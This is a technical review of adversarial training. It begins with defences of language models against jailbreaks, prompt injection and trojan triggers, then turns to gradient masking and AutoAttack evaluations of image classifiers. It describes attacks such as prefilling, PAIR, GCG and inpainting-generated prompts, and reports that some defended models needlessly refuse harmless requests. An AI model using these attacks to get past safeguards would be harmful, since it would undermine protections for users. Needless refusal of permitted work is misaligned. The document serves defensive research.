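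On Llama-3-8B, combining this with embedding attacks reduced PAIR's success rate from 14.3% with refusal training alone to 3.3%. Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, succeeded 6.8% of the time, down from 13.5%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama-2, the combined method took about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and was more robust on average. An untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

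The clearest benefit was in removing trojans. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that gave harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared, and fine-tuned them without using the phrase. Latent training did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all five. In one case, a scoring model rated the answers to prompts with the phrase at −8.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7 after latent training, where higher is safer. Perturbing activations directly helps here because nobody needs to guess the phrase.

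### How the methods compare under real text attacks

*MixAT* (2025), a later paper, compared existing attacks on embeddings, hidden layers and text with a mixed method, also called MixAT. For half of its training batches, the mixed method rewrites the harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text, so the perturbation starts from a real jailbreak attempt. The other batches use the original request.

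In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) retested several of these methods with newer attacks. One of these attacks, inpainting, uses a language model that can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, the model writes prompts that would naturally precede it. Hu and colleagues also propose distributional adversarial training (DAT), which generates 16 such prompts for each harmful behaviour and runs CAT on them.

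The table shows both sets of results for Llama-3-8B. Within each set, a request counts as successfully attacked if any of the attacks works on it. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous. Figures are comparable only within a set, because the two sets used different attacks and harmful requests, and the undefended model's scores on harmless requests also differ widely between them.

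| Training | What the attack changes | Attack success, 2025 tests | Harmless requests answered, 2025 tests | Attack success, 2026 tests | Harmless requests answered, 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | Embeddings | 82.5% | 48% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent | Hidden layers | 40% | 64% | 94% | 44% |
| Rewriting only | Text | 70% | 84% | – | – |
| MixAT | Text, then embeddings | 25% | 40% | – | – |
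| MixAT with GCG | Text, then embeddings | 15% | 48% | 77% | 46% |
| DAT | Generated text, then embeddings | – | – | 36% | 46% |

Training on embedding attacks alone stopped many individual attacks but gave little protection in the worst case. In the 2026 tests, GCG succeeded against CAT on 4% of requests and PAIR on 13%, but inpainting succeeded on 88%. In 2025, latent training did well only in a model its developers had released. When *MixAT* repeated the training with the public code, attacks succeeded on 67.5% of requests. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that the method is sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size.

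Training on text and embedding attacks together worked better than training on either alone. Llama-3-8B trained with MixAT, which perturbs the embeddings of rewritten requests, let through 25% of requests, compared with 82.5% when trained on embedding attacks alone and 70% when trained on rewriting alone. Training on the two attacks in separate batches let through 37.5%, so applying the perturbation to the rewritten text also helped. Adding GCG to a tenth of the training improved protection further but raised the cost of training Zephyr-7B from about $11 to $80, still well below the estimated $192 for R2D2.

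DAT's lead in the 2026 tests comes partly from its training data. It trains on prompts from the same kind of generator that supplies inpainting, the strongest test attack, so its result against inpainting doesn't measure robustness to an unfamiliar attack. When DAT trained on these prompts without embedding perturbations, inpainting succeeded on only 23% of requests, but an attack that tries many random variations of the prompt succeeded on 88%. With perturbations, the random-variation attack failed completely. DAT limits the number of perturbation steps but not the size of the perturbations, so there is no ε to choose.

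Embedding attacks have been less useful for defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. *SecPO* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against attacks with ten adjustable embeddings, in six configurations. Injections then succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text attacks. Its later experiments therefore use real-text attacks. It may also be possible to generate text attacks with less compute, since *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on short adversarial suffixes protects against much longer ones.

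### Needless refusals

Most of these methods made models refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's model would not respond to "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were also phrased as commands. It responded when asked politely, but it also responded to a polite request for bomb-making instructions. Of 5,700 MMLU questions formatted as chat messages, it refused 308, the CAT version of Zephyr-7B refused 217, and the original model refused none. Standard MMLU scores don't reflect this problem because the test normally omits chat formatting.

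Answers also get worse. Fu and Wang had a language model compare each model's answers with those of an older system. Mistral-7B won 91% of these comparisons before CAT and 16% after. Qwen2.5-7B fell much less, from 91% to 77%.

Better protection against harmful requests can come with fewer refusals of harmless ones. Zephyr-7B trained with MixAT let through 15% of harmful requests and answered 74% of harmless ones, compared with 67.5% and 50% when trained with CAT. Llama-3-8B, however, answered fewer harmless requests with MixAT than with CAT. Measured compliance also depends on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues measured 99.8% compliance on harmless requests they had generated themselves, but the publicly released version of their Llama-3-8B model answered only 64% of XSTest.

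Refusals can also inflate measured robustness. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it has never learned to stop once a harmful answer is under way. Prefilling attacks exploit this by supplying the opening words of the response.

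## Did the reported robustness hold up under stronger attacks?

The reported robustness did not hold up. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the original evaluations of feature scattering and adversarial interpolation gave accuracies of 60% to 70% under attack, far above those of PGD-trained networks. AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, later lowered both methods' accuracies to about 36%, below the 44% of a PGD-trained network.

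### The first results

Zhang and Wang's network trained with feature scattering reached 90.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.5% under 20-step PGD, compared with 85.7% and 44.9% for a PGD-trained network. Their strongest attack ran 100 steps of PGD on the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class. Under this attack, feature scattering scored 60.6% and PGD training scored 45.4%.

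The lead under that attack was smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, feature scattering scored 30.6% and PGD training 23.0%. On SVHN, the scores were 50.8% and 47.3%.

The reported accuracy of adversarial interpolation under attack was 68.7%. Bilateral Adversarial Training, the precursor that alters both image and label, had reported 58.6% and 66.9% for two of its networks.

### What the reviewers suspected

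The NeurIPS reviewers of Zhang and Wang's paper noticed several possible signs of gradient masking. The most striking came from a transfer attack, which builds perturbations on one network and tries them on another. Feature scattering kept 59.7% accuracy against perturbations built on an undefended network, slightly below the 60.6% it kept under the strongest direct attack. Transfer attacks can't use the target network's gradients, so they should do much less damage than direct attacks. One reviewer recalled that the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 86% accuracy under such a transfer attack.

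The same reviewer found the gap between the two losses suspicious. After 100 steps of PGD, accuracy was 68.6% with the cross-entropy loss and 60.6% with the CW loss, whereas the two usually give similar results on a robust network. Another reviewer objected that accuracy was still falling as the number of steps grew, and that the paper included no gradient-free attack.

A third reviewer questioned how Zhang and Wang had scored repeated attacks. They appeared to have run the attack five times and reported the lowest of the five accuracies. The correct method counts an image as robust only if it survives every run. If one run fools half the images and a second run fools the other half, the lowest accuracy is 50%, but the correct figure is 0% because no image survived both runs.

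Zhang and Wang replied that the figures listed as transfer results came from a direct attack and had been entered by mistake. In the corrected version, accuracy is 88.7% to 89.0% under attacks built on an undefended network, and 79.8% to 81.6% under attacks built on a second network trained with feature scattering. Two reviewers raised their scores, though one still thought the gradient-free attack Zhang and Wang had added was too weak, and the other was worried that nobody had noticed the mistake before submission.

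The correction removed the clearest warning sign, but it didn't show that the network's gradients were reliable. High accuracy under transfer attacks shows only that adversarial examples made for other networks don't work on this one. The reviewers also urged Zhang and Wang to release their code and model, and that release later made independent tests possible.

### AutoAttack and its scale-free loss

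Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning, so that a poor choice of settings could not make a defence look strong. It combines four attacks:

- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy** takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε.
- **Auto-PGD on a targeted loss** takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that turns the image into a chosen class. It treats the boundary between that class and the true one as flat and moves towards it.
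- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that improve its objective, for up to 5,000 queries to the network.

The second attack uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Write z_y for the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on for all the logits from largest to smallest. The untargeted form is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

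With logits of 3, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the DLR loss is −2/3. Multiplying every logit by 10 or adding 10 to each doesn't change it. But multiplying the logits by 10 reduces cross-entropy from 0.17 to about two billionths, and its gradient becomes almost zero. The DLR loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

The targeted form aims at a particular wrong class t:

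−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

The denominator has to change because the old one can cancel the numerator. If the true class ranked first and t ranked third, the ratio would always be −1, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent. Croce and Hein ran the untargeted DLR attack for comparison, although it is not part of AutoAttack.

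| | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation | Bilateral, network 1 | Bilateral, network 2 | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the network | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 34 |
| Clean accuracy | 89.98 | 90.25 | 92.80 | 92.82 | 87.14 |
| Reported under attack | 60.6 | 68.7 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 47.04 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 64.42 | 71.40 | 59.09 | 69.62 | 44.75 |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 48.96 | 49.40 | 40.33 | 36.58 | 46.03 |
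| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 37.29 | 37.54 | 33.61 | 29.73 | 44.28 |
| Targeted FAB | 38.48 | 38.99 | 31.19 | 29.10 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 59.12 | 66.88 | 64.22 | 66.77 | 53.10 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 36.64 | 36.45 | 29.35 | 26.93 | 44.04 |

Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 3 points lower than reported for the PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues, 24 points lower for feature scattering, 32 for adversarial interpolation, and 29 and 40 for the two Bilateral networks. The new methods kept their lead on clean images but not under attack.

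The PGD-trained network is deeper, with 34 layers instead of 28, but the extra depth probably doesn't explain its advantage. Chen and colleagues measured 47.3% under AutoAttack for PGD training on ResNet-18, and Lau and colleagues measured 44.7%, although ResNet-18 is much smaller than any network in the table.

The result for Bilateral Adversarial Training depends on which network is tested. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested a third network, which they describe as the strongest release, and measured 36.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its name ends in 8, while the names of the two networks in the table end in 4. The number apparently refers to the training budget in brightness levels. If so, the two networks in the table were attacked at twice the budget they were trained on.

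AutoAttack's figures appear close to final. Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with stronger ones of their own, and the results for feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and the third Bilateral network changed by at most 0.4 points. In April 2026, the public leaderboard RobustBench still listed 36.64% and 36.45% as the best known estimates for feature scattering and adversarial interpolation.

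### Worse results on other datasets

Feature scattering did far worse on datasets other than CIFAR-10. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) retrained it on CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested it with a guided attack, which uses a second network, whose gradients are not masked, to steer the search. The attack pulls the target network's logits on the altered image towards the second network's logits and away from those on the clean image.

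On CIFAR-100, a network trained with feature scattering had 42.0% accuracy under 100-step PGD, but only 3.0% under Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss and 1.1% under the guided attack. A PGD-trained network had 23.4% accuracy under the guided attack. On SVHN, the guided attack reduced accuracy to 19.0% for feature scattering and 46.3% for PGD training.

Naseer and colleagues also retested adversarial vertex mixup, which trains on points between an image and a copy of it with an exaggerated adversarial perturbation. Their label settings match those of the version that uses feature scattering. The method's accuracy fell from 70.4% under 100-step PGD to 46.4% under the guided attack on CIFAR-10, and from 43.2% to 1.9% on CIFAR-100.

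### Is gradient masking the whole explanation?

The feature scattering network was more vulnerable to an attack that doesn't use gradients than to one that does, which is a standard symptom of gradient masking. Square Attack, which is gradient-free, reduced its accuracy to 59.1%, while Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced it only to 64.4%. On the PGD-trained network, Auto-PGD was the stronger attack by 8 points.

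But unhelpful gradients were not the only problem. If they were, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, should have come close to the true figure, and it missed by more than 20 points. The attack that came closest, Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, follows gradients at every step, so the network's gradients do lead to adversarial examples if the attack combines them in the right way.

Square Attack may have failed because it accepts only changes that improve its objective. If the path to an adversarial example first passes through points where the objective is the same or worse, such a search will stop early, whether or not it uses gradients. "Gradient masking" fairly describes what happens to PGD on cross-entropy, but it is an incomplete explanation because the shape of the loss surface also hinders searches that use no gradients.

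Croce and Hein found that Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with five restarts, left the network trained with feature scattering at 62.0% accuracy. Switching to the untargeted DLR loss lowered this to 49.0%, and targeting each wrong class in turn lowered it to 37.3%. For the PGD-trained network, accuracy was 44.6%, 46.0% and 44.3% under the same three attacks, so neither change made much difference.

### Why the untargeted losses mislead

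Croce and Hein's usual explanation for the failure of cross-entropy, an overconfident network with vanishing gradients, cannot apply here. Label smoothing of 0.5 trains the network to give the true class a probability of only about 0.5 and each of the nine others about 0.056. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. At those probabilities, the attack lowers the true logit with a weight of 0.5 and raises each wrong logit with a weight of about 0.056. The gradient is not close to zero, but it favours no wrong class over another. It mostly lowers the true logit.

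Ma and colleagues showed that this emphasis on the true logit misdirects the attack. They split the CW loss into its two parts, lowering the true logit and raising the highest wrong one, and ran 20-step PGD on each part alone. On a PGD-trained network, either part alone made a weaker attack than the whole loss. On networks trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation or Bilateral Adversarial Training, raising the wrong logit alone worked better than the whole loss. Lowering the true logit alone did about as well as cross-entropy, which suggests that cross-entropy mainly lowered the true logit.

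They call this problem imbalanced gradients and illustrate it with a single input value that an attack can move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the true logit quickly at first, but also lowers the wrong one. Moving left raises the wrong logit until it overtakes the true one. At the starting point, the true logit has the steeper slope, so the attack goes right and ends at +2 with the answer still correct. They found a similar pattern in the adversarial interpolation network. In one example, the loss was flat in the direction that lowered the true logit but rose sharply in the opposite direction, so the attack could succeed only by raising the true logit.

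Their own attack therefore uses one part of the loss for its first 20 steps and the whole loss for the other 80, alternating which part it starts with at each restart. The untargeted version reduced accuracy to 42.2% for feature scattering and 45.1% for adversarial interpolation, compared with 69.4% and 73.1% under PGD with the same number of steps.

The DLR loss reduces the same imbalance, although Croce and Hein designed it to remove the effect of scale. This follows from differentiating it for a correctly classified image. Let a be the largest wrong logit and b the second-largest. For each unit of weight on raising a, the loss puts a weight of only

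(a − b) / (z_y − b)

on lowering the true logit. The CW loss gives both parts equal weight. Label smoothing makes the wrong logits nearly equal, so a − b is small. If the true logit is 2.4 and the two largest wrong ones are 0.2 and 0, the weight on the true logit is one-twelfth.

Tests that used the same optimiser with different losses fit this calculation. Under Auto-PGD, the network trained with adversarial interpolation kept an accuracy of about 64% with the CW loss and 49% with the untargeted DLR loss. For the PGD-trained network, the two accuracies differed by less than one point. The difference for feature scattering was in between, with accuracies of about 52% and 49%.

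### What targeting adds

An untargeted attack on the DLR or CW loss raises whichever wrong logit is currently highest. When the wrong logits are nearly equal, the attack may push towards a cat at one step, a frog at the next, and then a cat again. A targeted attack pushes towards the same class for all 100 steps. It can also reach a class that looks unpromising at the clean image but whose logit rises steeply further on.

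The results for FAB support this explanation. Even untargeted FAB compares the boundaries of all nine wrong classes at each step, instead of following whichever logit is highest. It left feature scattering with 40.8% accuracy, and targeting fixed classes lowered this by only 2.4 points, compared with 11.7 points for Auto-PGD on the DLR loss.

But targeting is not always enough. When Ma and colleagues aimed the ordinary CW loss at each class in turn, feature scattering fell to 43.4%, but adversarial interpolation still scored 66.3%. The targeted DLR attack reduced them to 37.3% and 37.5%. The attack on the CW loss used small fixed steps, while the DLR attack started with large ones, so the difference may not be due to the loss alone.

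Large steps strengthen PGD against networks trained with feature scattering or adversarial interpolation. Croce and Hein compared step sizes of ε/10 and 2ε, using ordinary PGD on cross-entropy. The larger step lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 57.3% for feature scattering and from 71.7% to 62.5% for adversarial interpolation. On the PGD-trained network, it weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 44.9% to 46.5%.

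A step of 2ε is as wide as the cube of allowed images. From any starting point, it moves each pixel to or past one of its limits, and the projection then sets the pixel to that limit. The search therefore jumps from corner to corner and can cross flat or misleading regions where small steps get stuck. Croce and Hein compare this search to a random one with some guidance from the gradient.

### Measuring the masking

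In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Carlos Gomes tried to measure directly how much masking occurs in feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and nine other published defences. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 test images, with a budget of 8/255 unless the row lists a different one.

| Measure | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation | Nine other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
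| Accuracy under FGSM minus accuracy under AutoAttack | 32.5 points | 37 points | 6 to 12.5 points |
| Fall in PGD accuracy when the budget doubles to 16/255 | 6 points | 3.5 points | 26 to 34 points |
| Cosine similarity of FGSM and PGD perturbations | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| Linearisation error | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.09 to 0.69 |

The second row shows the effect of doubling the budget, which gives an attack far more room. Every other defence lost at least 26 points, but adversarial interpolation dropped only from 73.5% to 70.0%, so PGD was making almost no use of the extra room against it. Even with no limit on the budget, when PGD could have turned each picture into something else, 4% of the images kept their correct label.

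Gomes measured linearisation error by using the gradient to make a straight-line prediction of the chosen class's logit after a perturbation, then dividing the prediction's error by the actual logit. On this measure, the two methods' outputs curve much more sharply near an image than those of the other defences.

Low similarity and high linearisation error suggest masking only when accuracy under PGD is also high. Three undefended networks had similarities of 0.06 to 0.29 and errors of 3.9 to 5.4, yet PGD succeeded on every image. The linearisation error also has a technical flaw, because adding a constant to all the logits changes it without changing the classifier.

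Gomes also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by comparing the network's outputs after random changes to the input. Accuracy under SPSA was 67% for feature scattering and 73% for adversarial interpolation, about the same as under PGD. As with Square Attack, replacing exact gradients with queries did not solve the problem.

Gomes's accuracies are all multiples of half a per cent, which suggests a sample of about 200 images. At that size, the 39% measured under AutoAttack for each method has a margin of error of about 7 points. The paper is also an informal preprint that still contains drafting notes, and in one of them Gomes admits doubt about an argument. But the differences in the table are too large for sampling error to explain, and the AutoAttack figures agree with those of Croce and Hein.

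### Which part of the training is responsible?

Feature scattering combines label smoothing of 0.5, a single attack step, and an objective that uses no labels. Any of these could have inflated its accuracy under PGD.

Label smoothing can make PGD fail without any adversarial training. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images with label smoothing of 0.9. It had 74.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, higher than either of their two adversarially trained networks. Its accuracy fell to 0.15% under an attack with 20 restarts, each from a starting point chosen to vary the network's outputs.

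FGSM was also stronger than 20-step PGD on this network, reducing accuracy to 67.2%, which is another sign of gradient masking. Attacks transferred from an ordinary network succeeded too. Feature scattering resisted transferred attacks, so its case is somewhat different.

Fu and colleagues attribute the effect to the logits' narrower range. In their experiments, the logits ran from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.3 to 2.2 with smoothing of 0.5. They argue that narrowing the range increases the distance between the points where two logits cross. However, shrinking all the logits by the same factor would not move those points or change the sign of the CW loss gradient that PGD follows. Smoothing must therefore also change the shape of the logits around each image, as the account of imbalanced gradients suggests.

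Ma and colleagues isolated smoothing more directly. They trained networks with and without it, at a strength of 0.5, and tested them with PGD and with their own attack:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Ma and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0% | 0% |
| Clean images, with smoothing | 10.9% | 0% |
| PGD training | 45.3% | 44.7% |
| PGD training, with smoothing | 51.2% | 44.5% |

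Smoothing raised the PGD-trained network's score under PGD by about 6 points and left its robustness under the stronger attack practically unchanged.

Label smoothing has a much larger effect when training uses weak one-step attacks. Naseer and colleagues built a deliberately flawed method, Mask-AT, which adds random noise, takes one FGSM step, and trains with smoothed labels. With noise of up to six times the perturbation budget and no smoothing, the network scored 0% under 20-step PGD. Increasing only the smoothing raised its score to about 75%.

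The training attack in that experiment was mostly random. Mask-AT clips the perturbation to the budget only after the FGSM step. If the step has size ε, any pixel whose noise exceeds 2ε ends at its limit in the noise's direction, regardless of the gradient. With noise of up to 6ε, this happens to two-thirds of the pixels. The network was therefore trained on few real adversarial examples, and smoothing alone was enough to make PGD fail.

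When Naseer and colleagues trained with ten attack steps instead of one, the effect shrank considerably. Their PGD-trained network with smoothing of 0.5 scored 46.8% under 100-step PGD and 44.7% under the guided attack, a gap no larger than without smoothing. Ma and colleagues found a gap of more than 6 points for similar training, so the two groups agree that PGD training helps prevent the problem but disagree about how much. Ma and colleagues suggest that PGD training pushes images towards particular wrong classes, which stops the network from treating all the wrong classes alike.

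This fits what happened to feature scattering. When Zhang and Wang removed smoothing, accuracy under 100-step PGD fell to 35.3%, close to the 36.6% that AutoAttack later measured with smoothing. Smoothing may therefore have raised accuracy under PGD by over 30 points while adding very little robustness. One of their reviewers had also noticed that a smoothing of 0.8 gave about 65% under the strongest attack, compared with 60% at 0.5, and wondered why they had not used 0.8. Given the Mask-AT results, a score that rises with smoothing looks more like a warning that the score overstates robustness.

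Masking doesn't require a label-free objective. Mask-AT and Bilateral Adversarial Training both use labels to create their perturbations, and both scored far higher under PGD than under stronger attacks. A label-free objective could still make masking worse. Zhang and Wang replaced feature scattering, which is label-free, with a label-guided perturbation and kept the other settings, including smoothing, the same. The resulting network scored 54.5% under 100-step PGD and 50.3% on the CW loss, a gap of about 4 points. With feature scattering, the scores were 68.6% and 60.6%, a gap of 8 points.

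The larger gap suggests more masking, but the higher scores could also reflect some additional robustness. An AutoAttack result for the label-guided network would help separate these effects. If that network scored above 36.6%, the label-free objective would have reduced robustness despite the higher scores.

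## Do relations among training examples add robustness?

Feature scattering combines an attack that ignores the labels with a coupling between the images of a batch. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper, who thought the coupling was new, asked them to separate the effects of the two. Their ablations (experiments that change one component at a time) partly do this, but the attacks they used for evaluation greatly overestimated the final network's robustness. Other methods use relations among examples in the training loss or the budget, and a few of them still slightly outperform PGD training when tested with AutoAttack.

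Coupling training examples cannot make an ideal attack any stronger. Under the usual budget, each image has its own cube of allowed perturbations and its own loss, so the worst perturbation of a batch consists of the worst perturbation of each image. Any benefit has to be indirect. Coupling might help an imperfect search find more harmful perturbations, or the network might learn features from the altered images that generalize better to unseen images.

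### The ablations of feature scattering

Zhang and Wang compared five ways of perturbing the training images on CIFAR-10. Three use the feature distance without labels and differ in which clean images each perturbed image moves away from: its own original, all images in the batch equally, or the ones the transport plan selects. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training perturbation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | CW loss, 100 steps | PGD minus CW |
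|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.3 | 18.3 | 26.2 | −7.9 |
| Guided by the true label | 86.9 | 54.5 | 50.3 | 4.2 |
| Scattering, each image matched with itself | 87.4 | 56.0 | 50.6 | 5.4 |
| Scattering, uniform matching | 90.0 | 54.7 | 51.4 | 3.3 |
| Scattering, optimal transport | 90.0 | 68.6 | 60.6 | 8.0 |

Taken at face value, the CW results suggest that coupling helps. Matching each image with itself, which removes the coupling, gave about the same score as the label-guided attack, so dropping the labels made little difference by itself. Uniform matching, which couples every image with every other, added less than a point. Optimal transport added ten points, so the whole advantage seems to come from how it chooses which images to match.

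However, the network trained with optimal transport lost 24 points when AutoAttack replaced the CW attack, more than twice its advantage over the self-matched network. If the self-matched network lost less than 14 points in the same test, it would score higher. This is quite possible, because the transport network also has the largest gap between PGD and CW scores, a possible sign of gradient masking. The random-noise figures are unreliable too. That network's accuracy under PGD was still falling, from 29.9% after 20 steps to 18.3% after 100, and label smoothing can produce scores of this size without any robustness.

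A re-run could settle the question by training all five networks several times, with and without label smoothing, and testing them with AutoAttack. It should also include an attack that uses labels and couples the images, the one combination missing from the table. Another reviewer asked for a comparison with PGD training that doesn't use the true labels, for instance by attacking the network's own prediction, which would show whether avoiding true labels helps when the attack is strong. Nobody appears to have published such a re-run. Regardless of the result for coupling, the full method would still trail PGD training by about seven points under AutoAttack.

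### What other images in the batch could contribute

Matching a picture with others in its batch might help because of how the transport formula sets the attack's direction, though Zhang and Wang do not make this argument. Suppose the clean logits of one cat picture point 5 degrees away from the average cat, towards "dog", and the initial noise turns them back to 4 degrees. If the plan matches the picture only with itself, the attack moves the logits away from 5 degrees and towards the average cat, which makes the picture easier to classify. If the plan spreads its weight over several cats, the attack moves the logits away from the average of those cats, and so further towards "dog". Other cats in the batch therefore make the direction depend less on the noise and more on what is unusual about the picture. Moving away from the average would also make an unusually clear cat clearer still,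 so it does not always raise the loss.

Zhang and Wang also tried IPOT, a solver designed to compute the exact transport distance without Sinkhorn's blurring, which should spread the weight less. Consistent with this account, accuracy under the CW attack fell from 60.6% with Sinkhorn to 56.9% with IPOT. But both figures come from the same unreliable attack, and ordinary variation between training runs could explain part of the difference.

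If the benefit comes from images of the same class, the number of classes should matter as much as the batch size. In a random batch of 60 from CIFAR-10, an image almost always shares its class with at least one other image, and on average with about six. In a CIFAR-100 batch of the same size, 55% of images are the only ones from their class, so the transport plan should do little more than match each of these with itself. The advantage of transport over self-matching should then shrink on CIFAR-100 and return with batches of 600. Zhang and Wang ran their matching experiment only on CIFAR-10, where batches larger than 60 did not help. Batches built from a single class, or from as many classes as possible, would test the idea more directly.

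Uniform matching depends on the class mix in a different way. It moves every image away from the same point, the average of all the clean features in the batch. If each image's logits sum to about zero, the classes in a balanced batch largely cancel out, and the direction depends on which classes are over-represented. With 60 images and ten classes, each class typically has six images, give or take two or three. A batch with nine cats would therefore push all its images away from "cat", including images of other classes. This may be why uniform matching, the most thorough coupling in the table, achieved so little.

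### Pulling classes apart with a triplet loss

Relations among examples can also enter after the attack, when the network updates its weights. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, started from an observation about PGD attacks: they move an image's features in among those of the wrong class, even in networks that PGD training has made fairly robust. Their method adds a penalty for this. Each penalty term involves three images:

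- the anchor, an image that PGD has attacked in the usual way,
- the positive, a clean image from the same class,
- the negative, a clean image from another class.

If D is the cosine distance between features in the last hidden layer and α is a margin, the triplet loss is

max(0, D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + α).

Suppose the distance from an attacked cat image to a clean cat image is 0.3, and its distance to a clean dog image is 0.2. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is 0.2. The loss reaches zero only when the attacked image is at least 0.1 closer to the clean cat than to the clean dog. Training minimises this loss together with cross-entropy on the attacked image and a small penalty on the size of the features. The attack still maximises only cross-entropy, so it treats each image separately.

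A randomly chosen dog image is often so far from the attacked cat image that the loss is already zero, and the model learns nothing from it. Mao and colleagues therefore choose as the negative the nearest image from another class within a sample of the training data. On CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD with 20 random restarts, accuracy was 45.2% for PGD training, 45.6% with random negatives and 50.0% with the nearest ones. Clean accuracy was also lower with random negatives, at 81.0% compared with 86.2% for the nearest. As in the feature scattering ablations, relating an image to others helped only when the method chose the others well.

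They also tested adversarial logit pairing, which pulls an image's logits towards those of its attacked version and involves no other images. It scored 46.0% under the same attack. The comparison suggests that most of the gain comes from the other images, although the two methods also use different layers and distance measures.

How close the negatives should be is less clear. Mao and colleagues searched samples of 250 to 2,000 images for close negatives. Robustness peaked at 500 to 1,000, so they concluded that very close negatives do harm. But under 20-step PGD, all four sample sizes scored between 50.2% and 51.2%, with no steady trend. The clear difference is between choosing negatives at random and searching a few hundred images for close ones.

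Unlike feature scattering, the triplet loss kept most of its gain under AutoAttack, reaching 47.4% accuracy against 44.0% for the PGD-trained network. That lead is smaller than the differences between PGD-trained networks from different groups, and Chen and colleagues nearly matched the triplet loss with PGD training alone on ResNet-18. The benefit also varied by dataset and network. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the triplet loss raised accuracy under the attack with restarts by 1.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.9. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it added about half a point under 20-step PGD.

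Other papers vary the triplet. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019), published a few months before Mao and colleagues' paper, measures the distance between two output vectors as the largest difference in any one coordinate. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) uses the clean image as the anchor and adds a second triplet to defend against invariance attacks, which change what a picture shows without changing the network's prediction.

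### Transport in the training loss

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, use the distance between the clean and perturbed batches in the opposite way to feature scattering. Their Sinkhorn Adversarial Training creates perturbations with ordinary seven-step PGD, then trains the network to reduce both the transport distance between the two batches' features and the cross-entropy loss on the attacked images.

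The distance needs a correction, because Sinkhorn's blurred plan gives a positive cost even between a batch and itself. If W(A, B) is the blurred cost of moving batch A to batch B, the penalty is

S(A, B) = W(A, B) − ½W(A, A) − ½W(B, B),

which is zero when the batches are identical. The parameter σ sets the amount of blurring. The cost is the squared straight-line distance, and for that cost a very large σ reduces S to the squared distance between the two batch averages. A small σ makes the penalty depend on which image goes with which.

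On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide network trained this way scored 49.3% under 10-step PGD, compared with 46.3% for PGD training. On CIFAR-100, with a training and test budget of 4/255, the scores were 42.1% and 39.9%, though clean accuracy was lower. Bouniot and colleagues trained the wide network for 400 epochs with their own method and 200 with the others, and they say each method took that long to converge. They did not use AutoAttack.

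Their tests of σ give little support to detailed matching on CIFAR-10. They averaged accuracy under PGD over all budgets from 0 to 16/255. A small network averaged 44.3% with σ = 1 and 44.4% with σ = 100, where the penalty compares little more than the batch averages. Its average fell to 36.4% with σ = 0.01, where the matching is sharpest. PGD training alone scored 44.2%, so the penalty added almost nothing on that network over this range of budgets. On CIFAR-100, σ = 1 did about two points better than σ = 100, while σ = 0.01 brought the average down to 4.2%.

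Like feature scattering's objective, the penalty would be zero if a cat image and a dog image swapped features completely, so only the cross-entropy term would reflect the two mistakes. *SemRoDe* (2024) describes a similar Sinkhorn distance between clean and attacked representations for text classifiers under word-replacement attacks.

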